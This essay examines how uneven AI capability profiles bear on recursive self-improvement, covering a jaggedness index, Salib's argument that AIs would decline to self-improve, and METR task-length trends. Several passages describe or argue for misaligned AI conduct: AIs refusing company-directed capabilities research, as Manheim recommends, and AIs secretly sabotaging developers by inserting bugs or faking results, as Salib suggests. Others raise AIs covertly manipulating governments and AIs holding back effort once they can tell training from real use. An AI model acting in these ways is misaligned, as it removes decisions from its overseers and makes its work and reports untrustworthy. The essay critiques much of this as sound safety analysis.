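# How the shape of AI capability profiles affects the risks of recursive self-improvement

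## What a capability profile is and how AI systems can improve themselves

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round. The classic version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

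Six decades later, many people who build AI take the prospect seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from AI companies and universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Good's argument assumes that machines can be ranked on a single scale. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010), noting that the argument works only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared between systems. The argument also needs his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis might fail because returns diminish, with a 10% gain in one generation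 leading to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the argument lack support.

A capability profile lists a system's level of performance on each of a set of skills, at one time or over time, instead of rating the system on a single scale. Chalmers showed that a version of Good's argument still works when capacities are considered separately. Suppose that systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, can build systems with even more of it. Suppose also that some other capacity H, which people care about for its own sake, rises when G rises far enough. Then, if nothing interferes, G grows explosively and H rises with it. But a capacity that does not rise with G stays where it was. Chalmers guessed that skill at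 calculation might keep pace with intelligence but wisdom might not.

The explosion can therefore be partial, and it can begin earlier than Good's wording suggests. In Chalmers's account, a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process if its strengths included the ability to improve itself or to design something better.

### Four features of a profile

An ability changes smoothly when it rises in small steps that earlier measurements foreshadow, and abruptly when it jumps in a way that they do not. Whether a change looks smooth or abrupt depends partly on how it is measured. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs. Researchers usually rate them in Elo points, and Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength that determines the odds of a win. Linear progress in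 Elo is therefore exponential progress in the odds. Ord also compares the average time between a system's mistakes with its percentage of correct answers. The time can grow rapidly towards infinity while the percentage rises only slightly as it nears 100. A report of a sudden leap therefore needs to name its measure, and researchers still dispute whether the "emergent" abilities of language models are real jumps or products of the scoring.

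A capability profile is jagged, or uneven, when its strengths and weaknesses across skills differ markedly from the human pattern. The definition needs this comparison because no person is equally good at everything either. Some writers call an even profile "smooth", which can be confused with smooth progress over time, but a system can improve gradually at every skill and remain jagged throughout.

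Self-assessment is a system's own estimate of what it can do and where it will fail. Calibration measures how reliable that estimate is by comparing stated confidence with actual success. If a well-calibrated system gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks, it completes about seventy. Self-improvement requires deciding which changes to keep, and the person or system making that decision can use this estimate.

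A blind spot is a class of situations in which a system fails and its own checks do not reveal the failure. A model that is poor at arithmetic, and therefore uses a calculator, has an ordinary weakness and a jagged profile, but no blind spot there. A system can also score very well on average at a skill and still fail every time on one narrow kind of input. A list of average scores will not reveal this problem, and if the system tests its successors with the same checks, it can pass the fault on to them undetected.

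### Putting a number on unevenness

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure how jagged a model is. One first picks a list of skills, which may be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. One then expresses the model's score on each task in human terms:

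z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around that average. A z of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. Next comes clipping. With a limit C of 3, for instance, every value above 3 counts as 3 and every value below −3 counts as −3. Without some such limit one wildly superhuman score would swamp the others, and a task that no human can do at all could produce an infinite value. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

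J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. J runs from 0 to C.

Morris and colleagues calculated the index for two earlier Google models, using a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) as the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in mathematics, where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its z-score is 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, where the human average is 64.2% and the standard deviation is 22.8 points, so its z-score is −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from it, so the index is about 1.50.

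| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on both tasks, and its profile is more even because it gained more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues make clear that two tasks can only illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores, and here the mathematics score is measured against expert performance while the puzzle score is measured against ordinary human performance.

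Even with a long list of tasks, the index would leave out much that matters for self-improvement. An index of 0 means that a system's performance relative to humans is the same on every task, so the system can be uniformly weak or uniformly strong. The index also does not depend on where the peaks are. Swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores would leave J at 1.50, although a peak in software engineering matters far more to AI research than a peak in poetry.

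Clipping can make J fall even as a system's lead in coding, the skill that drives recursive self-improvement, grows. For example, a system might be 4 standard deviations above humans in coding and 1 above them in planning. Clipped at 3, its scores are 3 and 1, and J is 1. If its successor reaches 9 and 2, the clipped scores are 3 and 2, and J falls to 0.5, even though the true gap has grown from 3 to 7. The full profile is therefore more useful than J for monitoring recursive self-improvement. Morris and colleagues use the profile this way, treating spikes in coding and other AI research skills as a possible sign that self-improvement is under way.

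### What changes when an AI improves an AI

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware can together form a self-improvement loop, so it is too narrow to think of self-improvement as a program rewriting itself. The process is recursive if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Neither AI doing a larger share of the work nor an improvement to one component is enough to establish this.

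One way an AI could improve itself is by finding ways to further train its own weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. This training can change the shape of a profile as well as its height. Morris and colleagues suggest, as an untested possibility, that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes models more jagged because it optimizes them for particular goals.

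An AI system can also improve itself by changing the code around the model, often called its harness or scaffold, while leaving the weights alone. This code gives the model its instructions, connects it to tools and governs how it works through a task. Changing it takes few resources, and Ord notes that one turn of the loop can take seconds. But he expects the gains to run out soon. An unchanged model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold might get somewhat better, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off.

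Building a successor takes longer, roughly months per round. The AI might develop a cheaper or more effective version of pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from a vast body of data. The successor may have a different capability profile from its predecessor, without the old weaknesses but with new ones, and its goals may differ too.

The remaining route is to run more copies of the same system, run them faster, or build more and better chips to run them on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes this from a gain in capability. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs. A gain in efficiency works like adding more automated researchers. But extra copies have the same profile as the original.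 If a system cannot judge which experiments are worth running, a thousand copies of it will run many experiments but choose them no better. New hardware can also be very slow to arrive. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades.

### Who starts the improvement, and for what purpose

In an earlier sketch of his idea, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and then asking it "to design a far more economical and larger machine". The machine does the designing, but people start the process and want the result. Similarly, in most present-day work, a company picks the target, pays for the computing power and decides whether to use the result. This is company-directed improvement, whether the AI does a tenth of the work or nearly all of it.

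Improvement is AI-initiated when a system changes itself or builds a successor to serve its own ends, for example to become better able to reach a goal it already has.

This distinction is separate from the question of how much human labour remains, though the two are easily confused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases in which AI systems generate, evaluate and implement most of the improvements with limited human direction. A loop could come close to that while still following a company's orders and pursuing the company's goal, whereas a single unauthorised edit by an AI to its own code would be AI-initiated, however small. Laboratories also use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some use it for any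 AI feedback on model development and others only for a fully autonomous process. It also reports that the work laboratories now describe, such as Anthropic's, remains under human supervision.

The difference affects what a rule prohibits. Field and colleagues quote a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Such a rule forbids an AI to improve itself on its own initiative but permits company-directed improvement at any speed, as long as a human has approved it.

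Chalmers acknowledged that disasters, active prevention or unwillingness could stop a system from using its capacity to build a better one. An AI's unwillingness could directly prevent improvement that the AI itself has to start. If a company has decided to go ahead, the AI's unwillingness matters only to the extent that the AI can refuse the work or persuade the company to stop.

### Likelihood and danger

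All of these cases raise questions of likelihood, the chance that AI systems will modify AI systems, and danger, the harm that follows if they do. Good's text separated the two. He thought the intelligence explosion was certain once the first ultraintelligent machine existed. He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Gizmodo includes it.

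Ord gives several reasons why the process could be dangerous even if every round worked. It would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, and a single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt every later one. Larger jumps between successive models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. The order in which abilities arrive matters too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automated research could deliver offensive capabilities before the defences against them, or the other way round.

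The same feature of a capability profile can lower one risk and raise another. For example, a system might write excellent code but have a poor grasp of context and be unable to carry a plan across several fields. It would need people to fill those gaps, so it would be less likely to run a cycle of improvement alone. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly argued that models with uniform ability could improve themselves along every necessary dimension, while uneven ones would get stuck. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a highly jagged system poses a lower risk of autonomous loss of control, though they call for empirical research on this point. They add that strong coding combined with weak contextual awareness could raise the risk of accidents, because the system may pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. If a company used such a system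 to help train its successor, with instructions to raise a test score, it might make a change that raises the score but damages something the test does not measure. The successor would then carry that damage into the next round.

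## The argument that a capable AI would decline to improve itself

Writers on recursive self-improvement usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the common reason, which is that a system can probably get more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Salib first circulated the argument in May 2023 and posted a condensed version on the AI Alignment Forum, and Lawfare published the fuller paper a year later.

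Salib takes the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people and replaces the human builders with an AI. The argument has three premises: alignment is hard, any goal can go with any level of ability (the orthogonality thesis), and nearly every goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources (instrumental convergence). None of these premises requires the builder to be human, so if they make it dangerous for people to build something smarter than themselves, they make it dangerous for an AI too. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it did.

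Salib found one earlier academic paper that formally examined an AI's incentive to improve itself, an unpublished manuscript by Joshua Gans. Gans's economic models assume that an AI can improve itself only by building narrower models that specialise in gathering power, and that it cannot solve alignment. Salib's argument doesn't depend on either assumption.

A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same idea. It argues that a misaligned AI cannot take off quickly unless people build one that can solve alignment, because no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might have different goals. Salib claims only that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely" once it becomes possible. This is easier to defend, because human researchers are capable agents, and many of them work on more powerful AI while believing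 that it might turn out misaligned.

### Why copying the objective is not enough

An AI that makes paper clips might want a stronger successor to make more of them. It would seem to have an advantage over human builders, because human values are vague and hard to write down, while the AI's objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour during training, is code that it could copy.

A direct copy can backfire if the function rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, because the original has then created a stronger competitor for the same steel. The original could avoid this by having both systems serve a single shared function, or by retraining itself instead of creating a second system. Salib argues that either approach would still fail, because the original may not care about its objective function at all.

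The reason is goal misgeneralization, in which a system can learn during training to pursue something that correlates with the reward but differs from the goal the reward function defines. Salib illustrates it with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment. Each key opened one chest, and the AI earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the AI with twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. Salib reports that the AI still collected every available key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as highly as the chests they open.

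The paper clip AI could be in the same position. Its reward function rewarded clips, but it made them by bending metal, and it may have come to value bending for its own sake. It trains a successor under the same function. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster, earns large rewards for it and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the function's measure, but the original sees it as a rival that uses up metal for something worthless.

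Salib expects misgeneralization to be the normal result in highly capable systems. During training, many goals correlate with the intended one, so a system will probably learn one of these first and build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but can hardly do so by thinking about how many descendants they will have. And developers discard systems they catch pursuing the reward signal directly, for example by tampering with it.

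To get the successor it wants, the AI would therefore have to transfer the goals it actually learned. These are spread across billions of parameters in a form that researchers cannot read reliably, and Salib sees no reason why the AI would find it easier. He concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

The keys experiment supports part of this argument by showing that a learned goal can differ from the training objective. But it doesn't show how much the goals of one generation of a large model would differ from those of the next. An AI might also have tools that human researchers lack, since it can make exact copies of itself and experiment on them.

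### Three abilities in six orders

Whether an AI holds back depends, in Salib's account, on three abilities:

- **Self-improvement (SI)** is the ability to make a more capable AI than itself, which requires research beyond the current state of the art.
- **Risk apprehension (RA)** is the ability to see that a more capable successor might not share its goals.
- **Alignment (AL)** is the ability to give a successor the goals that it wants the successor to have.

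An AI that can improve itself but does not see the risk will go ahead. If it sees the risk but cannot yet align its successors, it will wait. If it can align them, it will go ahead. Its behaviour therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk and aligning its successors. For each of the six possible orders, the table gives Salib's prediction, his initial danger rating, and his rating of a world in which that order was likely.

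| Scenario | Order | What the AI does | Initial danger | Danger if likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SI, RA, AL | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2 | SI, AL, RA | Improves itself at once and never stops | High | Low |
| 3 | RA, SI, AL | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low | Low |
| 4 | RA, AL, SI | Waits until it can both align a successor and improve itself | Low | Low |
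| 5 | AL, RA, SI | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |
| 6 | AL, SI, RA | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib's treatment of scenario 4 is inconsistent. He first rates it low in danger, but later groups it with scenarios 5 and 6 as cases that "initially seem quite dangerous", because an AI that has already solved alignment will improve itself as far as possible. The later description fits better, because in all three scenarios the AI can align a successor before it can build one, so it has no reason to wait once it can build one. The "pause" in scenario 4 is a period when the AI is unable to improve itself. Only scenarios 1 and 3 contain a time when the AI could improve itself and chooses not to.

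Salib thinks scenario 3 is by far the most likely, because he ranks risk apprehension as the easiest of the abilities and alignment as the hardest. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding, plus an advanced grasp of machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because few of the possible capable AIs are aligned, and a search for one would probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first.

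To him, people and AI systems seemed to fit this ranking. Most people can follow the arguments for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. OpenAI's GPT-4, his example of an AI system, could explain the risk arguments but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

#### The probability adjustment

The last column of the table gives Salib's response to the worry that his ranking is wrong. For each of the other orders, he asks what the world would have to be like for that order to be likely, and he usually finds that such a world would be safer for other reasons.

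For scenarios 4, 5 and 6 to be likely, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon and could then align AI to themselves.

Scenarios 2, 5 and 6 are likely only if alignment is easier than recognising the risk. Alignment would have to arise by accident or as a by-product, so the orthogonality thesis would be false. Capable AIs might then adopt their creators' values, which would be bad if the creator was itself a misaligned AI. Salib finds it hard to think of a mechanism for this. He also considers the alternative that sufficiently intelligent systems recognise and adopt moral facts, which would be good if those facts matched human values.

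Scenario 1 is the exception, in which an AI can improve itself before it sees the risk of doing so. It would stop once it saw the risk, and Salib expects this to happen at about human level, since nearly all people can understand the risk. But he leaves the rating at "moderate or high", and the outcome depends on how much the AI improves before it stops. An AI that improved itself for two years before it saw the risk might already be far beyond human control.

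Even for scenario 3, the paper's text calls the total risk from self-improvement moderate, although its table lists it as "low". On Lawfare's podcast, Salib put the point more cautiously, saying that if risk apprehension comes first, the danger is "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

### Where the shape of the profile enters

Ranking abilities by difficulty predicts the order in which AIs will acquire them only if easier abilities come before harder ones. To support this step, Salib explicitly assumes that general capability exists and that AI progress usually raises it continuously. He therefore assumes a fairly even capability profile that rises smoothly. His evidence is that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way. He acknowledges that chess engines and protein-folding programs reached superhuman levels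 without any general ability, but he expects self-improvement to come from general systems. In a footnote to the forum version, he concedes that either assumption might be false.

The comparison between GPT models does not settle which ability will arrive first, because models can improve steadily at every skill and still have a jagged profile. If one skill improves much faster than another, it can reach its required level first even though people find it harder.

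Heavy training on research engineering could make a model able to improve itself before it can recognize the risks that doing so poses to it. This is scenario 1, the one that Salib's adjustment does not make safe. A developer can check automatically whether code runs or a test score rises, and can reward a model millions of times for success. There is no comparable test of whether a model understands that its successor's goals might conflict with its own. A company that wants faster research also has more reason to train engineering skill than to train this understanding.

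He anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, where he grants that the order might depend on how much effort goes into each ability. He replies that the easier abilities seem to be part of the harder ones, so work on self-improvement would also be work on risk apprehension. If that is right, a jagged profile makes little difference, because a system capable of self-improvement would also be capable of risk apprehension.

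The dispute is therefore about whether improving an AI requires understanding one's own goals. Salib argues that an agent with no awareness of its goals would not know in which direction to improve. But a company can supply the direction. An AI told to raise a model's score on a set of programming problems can search for better training methods without any view of what it wants itself.

Salib recognises that people might build narrow systems of this kind. He calls them a serious danger in the Lawfare paper and "extremely dangerous" in the forum version. He sets them aside because humans would be in charge, so the process would not be *self*-improvement in his sense. Excluding these systems keeps them from counting against his claim about the motives of goal-directed AIs, but it leaves out a case much closer to what companies do when they assign AI research to AI systems.

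An AI with an uneven profile can also describe a danger without acting on it. GPT-4's explanations show that a model can reproduce the argument when someone asks for it. Salib's prediction also requires the AI to notice, while working on a successor, that the argument applies to what it is doing, believe it, and give it enough weight to change its plan. A model could write an excellent essay on goal misgeneralization and speed up a training run for its replacement the same day, without connecting the two. Evaluators who tested only the essay would credit the model with risk apprehension that its conduct doesn't show.

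The probability adjustment also depends on the single scale. Salib treats the order in which AIs gain abilities as a sign of how hard the problems are. On this view, if AIs learn alignment early, it must be easy, so people will solve it soon. The inference fails if the AI's profile is jagged. An AI might learn alignment early because a company trained it intensively on alignment research, or because it has an unusual talent for the problem, while human researchers remain stuck. People would then face the danger of scenarios 4, 5 and 6 without the prospect of solving alignment soon.

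### How the decision depends on self-assessment

Even an AI that sees the risk has to estimate its size. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Salib. Suppose that an AI values staying unchanged at 1, an aligned successor at 3 and a misaligned successor at 0, all judged by its own goals. If p is the chance that the successor is aligned, building it is worth 3p on average. The AI should go ahead only if

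3p > 1, that is, if p > 1/3.

Suppose the true chance of aligning the successor is 0.2. A well-calibrated AI calculates 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, and abstains. An AI that believes the chance is 0.5 expects 1.5 and builds the successor, but on average it gets 0.6. Both AIs have the same goals and understand that a successor might be misaligned. They differ only in their estimate of their own skill at alignment.

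| | Believed chance | Expected value of building | Decision | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated AI | 0.2 | 0.6 | Stay unchanged | 1 |
| Overconfident AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | Build | 0.6 |

An AI that underrates its chance of aligning a successor is less likely to improve itself. If the true chance were 0.6 and the AI believed it was 0.3, it would stay at 1 even though improving itself would yield 1.8 on average. Salib's argument thus depends on AIs seeing the risk and not greatly overrating their ability to align a successor. Experiments can test how well language models predict their own successes.

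Good calibration protects the AI's goals, but not necessarily people. If an AI with harmful goals correctly judges that it has a 0.9 chance of passing them on to a successor, it will go ahead and probably succeed. The AI values that outcome at 3, but it may be a disaster for everyone else.

### Improvements that look safe to the AI

Many critics reply that an AI could become far more capable without building a new mind with goals of its own. Commenters on the forum version, including Wei Dai, suggested several cautious improvements. People already enhance themselves with medication, meditation and deliberate practice, usually without harm. An AI could move to faster processors, attach a calculator or a search engine, or train narrow systems to use as tools. It could also make copies of itself, forbid them to make further copies, and delete them after a short time or at the end of a task,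 so that their goals have little chance to drift. Each safe gain might also make the AI better at proving that a larger change is safe.

Salib's paper had already considered an AI that copies itself or gets faster hardware. An exact copy has the same goals word for word, but if the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", the two copies are competitors. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members wants, as corporations and governments do. He thinks faster hardware is less risky for the AI, but that a large increase in speed might change its priorities, and that building chip factories would give people a chance to notice.

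Salib, replying on the forum as petersalib, conceded that some improvements carry less risk and that the essay should define "self-improvement" better. He proposed limiting the term to changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. He added that the safer improvements seem less likely to transform what a system can do.

After this concession, the argument covers only changes that endanger the AI's goals, and it leaves open how far an AI could get without such changes. That depends partly on the shape of its capability profile. If an AI is already strong in every skill that research requires, a million short-lived copies might be enough to do great harm. But more copies will not supply an essential skill that the AI lacks, so it may have to risk the kind of retraining that Salib has in mind.

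#### Small steps and backups

One commenter proposed that an AI could change itself in small steps, check after each one whether its values had changed, and restore a backup if they had. The essay *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* goes further, claiming that misalignment is a danger only when an AI builds a successor, not when it modifies itself.

Salib rejects that distinction. Whether the AI builds a new system or changes its own code, the resulting system may have different goals. If it does, Salib argues, it will want to keep them and will refuse to go back. The AI might in principle predict the change just before it happened and stop, but he doubts it could do so reliably without being able to read the relevant parameters.

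His reply is convincing when the changed AI controls the backup. It is weaker when the original keeps running and tests the new version in isolation, because what the new version wants matters only if it can escape or cheat on the tests. Some coding agents already test and roll back their own changes, but they mainly test whether the code performs better. The method would fail if the tests missed a change in goals.

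Small risks also compound over many steps. Suppose the threefold gain in the earlier illustration takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of preserving the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, barely above the threshold of one third.

#### Goals that are easy to copy

Caution about self-improvement might be weakest in the AIs that people should trust least. An AI with a simple, explicit goal, such as maximizing the number of paper clips, might find it easy to verify that a successor shares that goal, whereas one with complicated and humane values would find this hard.

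Salib's account of misgeneralization offers a partial answer. An AI trained on a simple objective function may not learn a simple goal, and the learned goal is the one it would have to transfer. But this answer holds only for AIs whose goals emerge from training. If a future design let an AI write down its goal exactly and prove that a new version would pursue it, most of the difficulty would disappear, and a single-minded AI might be the first to benefit.

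### Selection and racing

Recursive self-improvement could begin even if most AIs declined to build a successor that might not share their goals, because one AI that went ahead would be enough. That AI might not care about the risk, or might wrongly believe that it had solved alignment. If each of 100 AIs independently had only a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Overconfident AIs would also be overrepresented among those that went ahead, so the successors they built would be less likely to share their builders' goals than the average AI's estimate suggests.

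Against this, Salib argues that the first AI able to improve itself will be alone, and that a small group can coordinate more easily than today's dozens of human laboratories. Copies of one AI are also far from independent, so 100 of them might reach the same decision for the same reasons. But Salib notes that people may continue to produce new AIs until there are too many to coordinate.

Competition gives even a careful AI a reason to build a successor. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI may reason, as companies do, that if it refuses, a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. In the numerical illustration, suppose the AI thinks its goals have only a 30% chance of surviving if it refuses, because a rival will probably build something that overrides them. Staying unchanged is then worth 0.3 instead of 1, and the threshold for p falls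 from one third to one tenth. A perfectly calibrated AI with a true p of 0.2 would now build the successor. The same commenter expects training and selection to favour AIs that hold convenient beliefs, such as the belief that existing alignment techniques will probably work on a successor. Competition would then raise the AIs' estimates of p as well as lower the threshold.

Another participant thought that AIs might escape the race more easily than people. People often race because they are unsure whether the danger is real. AIs should agree more about the danger as they get better at thinking clearly, while human abilities stay the same.

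Salib also expects AIs to be better able to cooperate. They might show one another their code to verify each other's intentions, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could partly infer the copy's plans. He concedes that reading another AI's intentions from its code may be hard. He adds that the situation may be more like a stag hunt, where everyone prefers restraint as long as the others keep to it, than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by building no matter what the others do.

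Finally, Salib suggests that AIs might also stop people from building more powerful systems by corrupting research data, inserting bugs, damaging hardware or faking results to mislead researchers. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. It would make recursive self-improvement less likely, but AIs secretly sabotaging their developers would also be a serious loss of control. One commenter doubted that this arrangement would be stable and asked what would happen next.

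### Should AIs refuse to build their successors?

Salib predicts what AIs would choose for themselves. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim instead says what they should choose, and he addresses much of the essay to near-future AI systems. He asks them to refuse capabilities research, which is work that makes AI more powerful, even when a company orders it. His proposal therefore covers the company-directed improvement that Salib's argument leaves out.

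Manheim tells capable AI systems that they have little to gain from helping to build the next generation. A model that helps is creating a replacement rather than improving itself. The company will try to shape the new model's goals to its own interests, and will probably discard the old model. Helping also speeds up a race that the company might lose. Manheim argues that even an AI that cares nothing for its own survival or for humans should hesitate, because uncontrolled competition among AIs could be nearly as bad for AIs as for people. He says AIs should do only work that clearly favours safety until there is robust alignment and effective oversight.

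Manheim concedes that current systems lack the agency to act on this argument. He expects that to change, because self-directed research requires the same strategic awareness that would let an AI recognize the problem. Salib similarly claims that the ability to recognize risk is part of self-improvement. A jagged system might do the research without this awareness, which weakens both claims.

Some replies to the essay describe AIs refusing in tabletop exercises, in which people act out future scenarios. In one exercise, the AIs were all misaligned and declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the result. In another, the American AI refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted ran the laboratories, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress. Human players made these decisions, so the exercises show that people find the reasoning natural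 when they play an AI, but provide no evidence about how an AI would behave.

Other replies concern companies' power over their systems. Manheim notes that a company can punish refusals or try again until a model complies. When one commenter asks whether training could remove the refusals, another answers that this might not work well if the model could tell training from real use. A further comment warns that an irresponsible company could misuse safety techniques, because methods designed to stop an AI from deliberately doing poor work would also stop it from secretly holding back on capabilities research. The commenter does not think such refusals are likely enough to count heavily against developing the methods.

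One commenter objected that an AI might lose very little by refusing. An AI as good at research as a top human might find it fairly easy to become more capable while keeping its values, for example by choosing its own training material. The methods that produced the AI would already suit systems like it, and it could study and rerun them. With a few months' lead, it might be able to take the slower, more careful path and still stay ahead of its rivals. The commenter still agreed that AIs should refuse both self-improvement and capabilities research.

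An AI that wanted more time might act covertly instead of openly refusing to improve itself. One participant imagined it manipulating governments into slowing research, or arranging a catastrophe as a warning, while it worked on aligning its own successor. This would be worse than open refusal because it would take the decision away from people, who can listen to a refusal or overrule it.

### The predicted plateau

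Based on the scenario he considers most likely, Salib expects progress to level off rather than accelerate when AIs reach roughly the level of an average human, at least "if the AIs have any say". Such AIs would understand the danger of a misaligned successor but could not yet remove it. People would face the same problem with about the same ability, so they would have a fair chance of solving it first.

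An AI with a jagged profile may have no single moment when it reaches human level overall, so it is hard to say when the test should begin. The prediction would make more sense if it were based on the abilities that matter to the argument. A plateau should then begin once an AI can build a better successor but cannot yet align it, and recognizes that the successor might not share its goals.

The condition that the AI has a say matters even more. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), improvements in the company's Claude chatbot led to coding agents and then to more autonomous agents. Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable ones without human help. Companies would direct such progress, so it would not refute Salib's claim about what AIs would choose. A slowdown would not confirm his forecast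 either, since it might come from a shortage of chips, diminishing returns or a human decision to pause.

A real test of Salib's argument would need an AI that could improve itself, was free to choose and had not been told which choice its developers preferred. His explanation would gain support if the AI repeatedly declined, but less often when researchers gave it a reliable method for aligning its successor. If it understood the risk, knew it had no such method and improved itself anyway, that would be evidence against his central prediction.

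## A steady trend in task length and the abrupt changes it can hide

Salib's ranking of abilities assumes that general capability rises continuously. The best-known evidence for this comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can be before an AI model fails at it too often. On a logarithmic chart, its estimates for leading models have risen along a nearly straight line since 2019, and many forecasts of recursive self-improvement extend that line. But the line can keep the same slope while models quickly go from rarely finishing a particular piece of work, such as a month of AI research, to finishing it routinely.

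### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

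p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

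| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

These readings come from a January update in which METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The update put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat.

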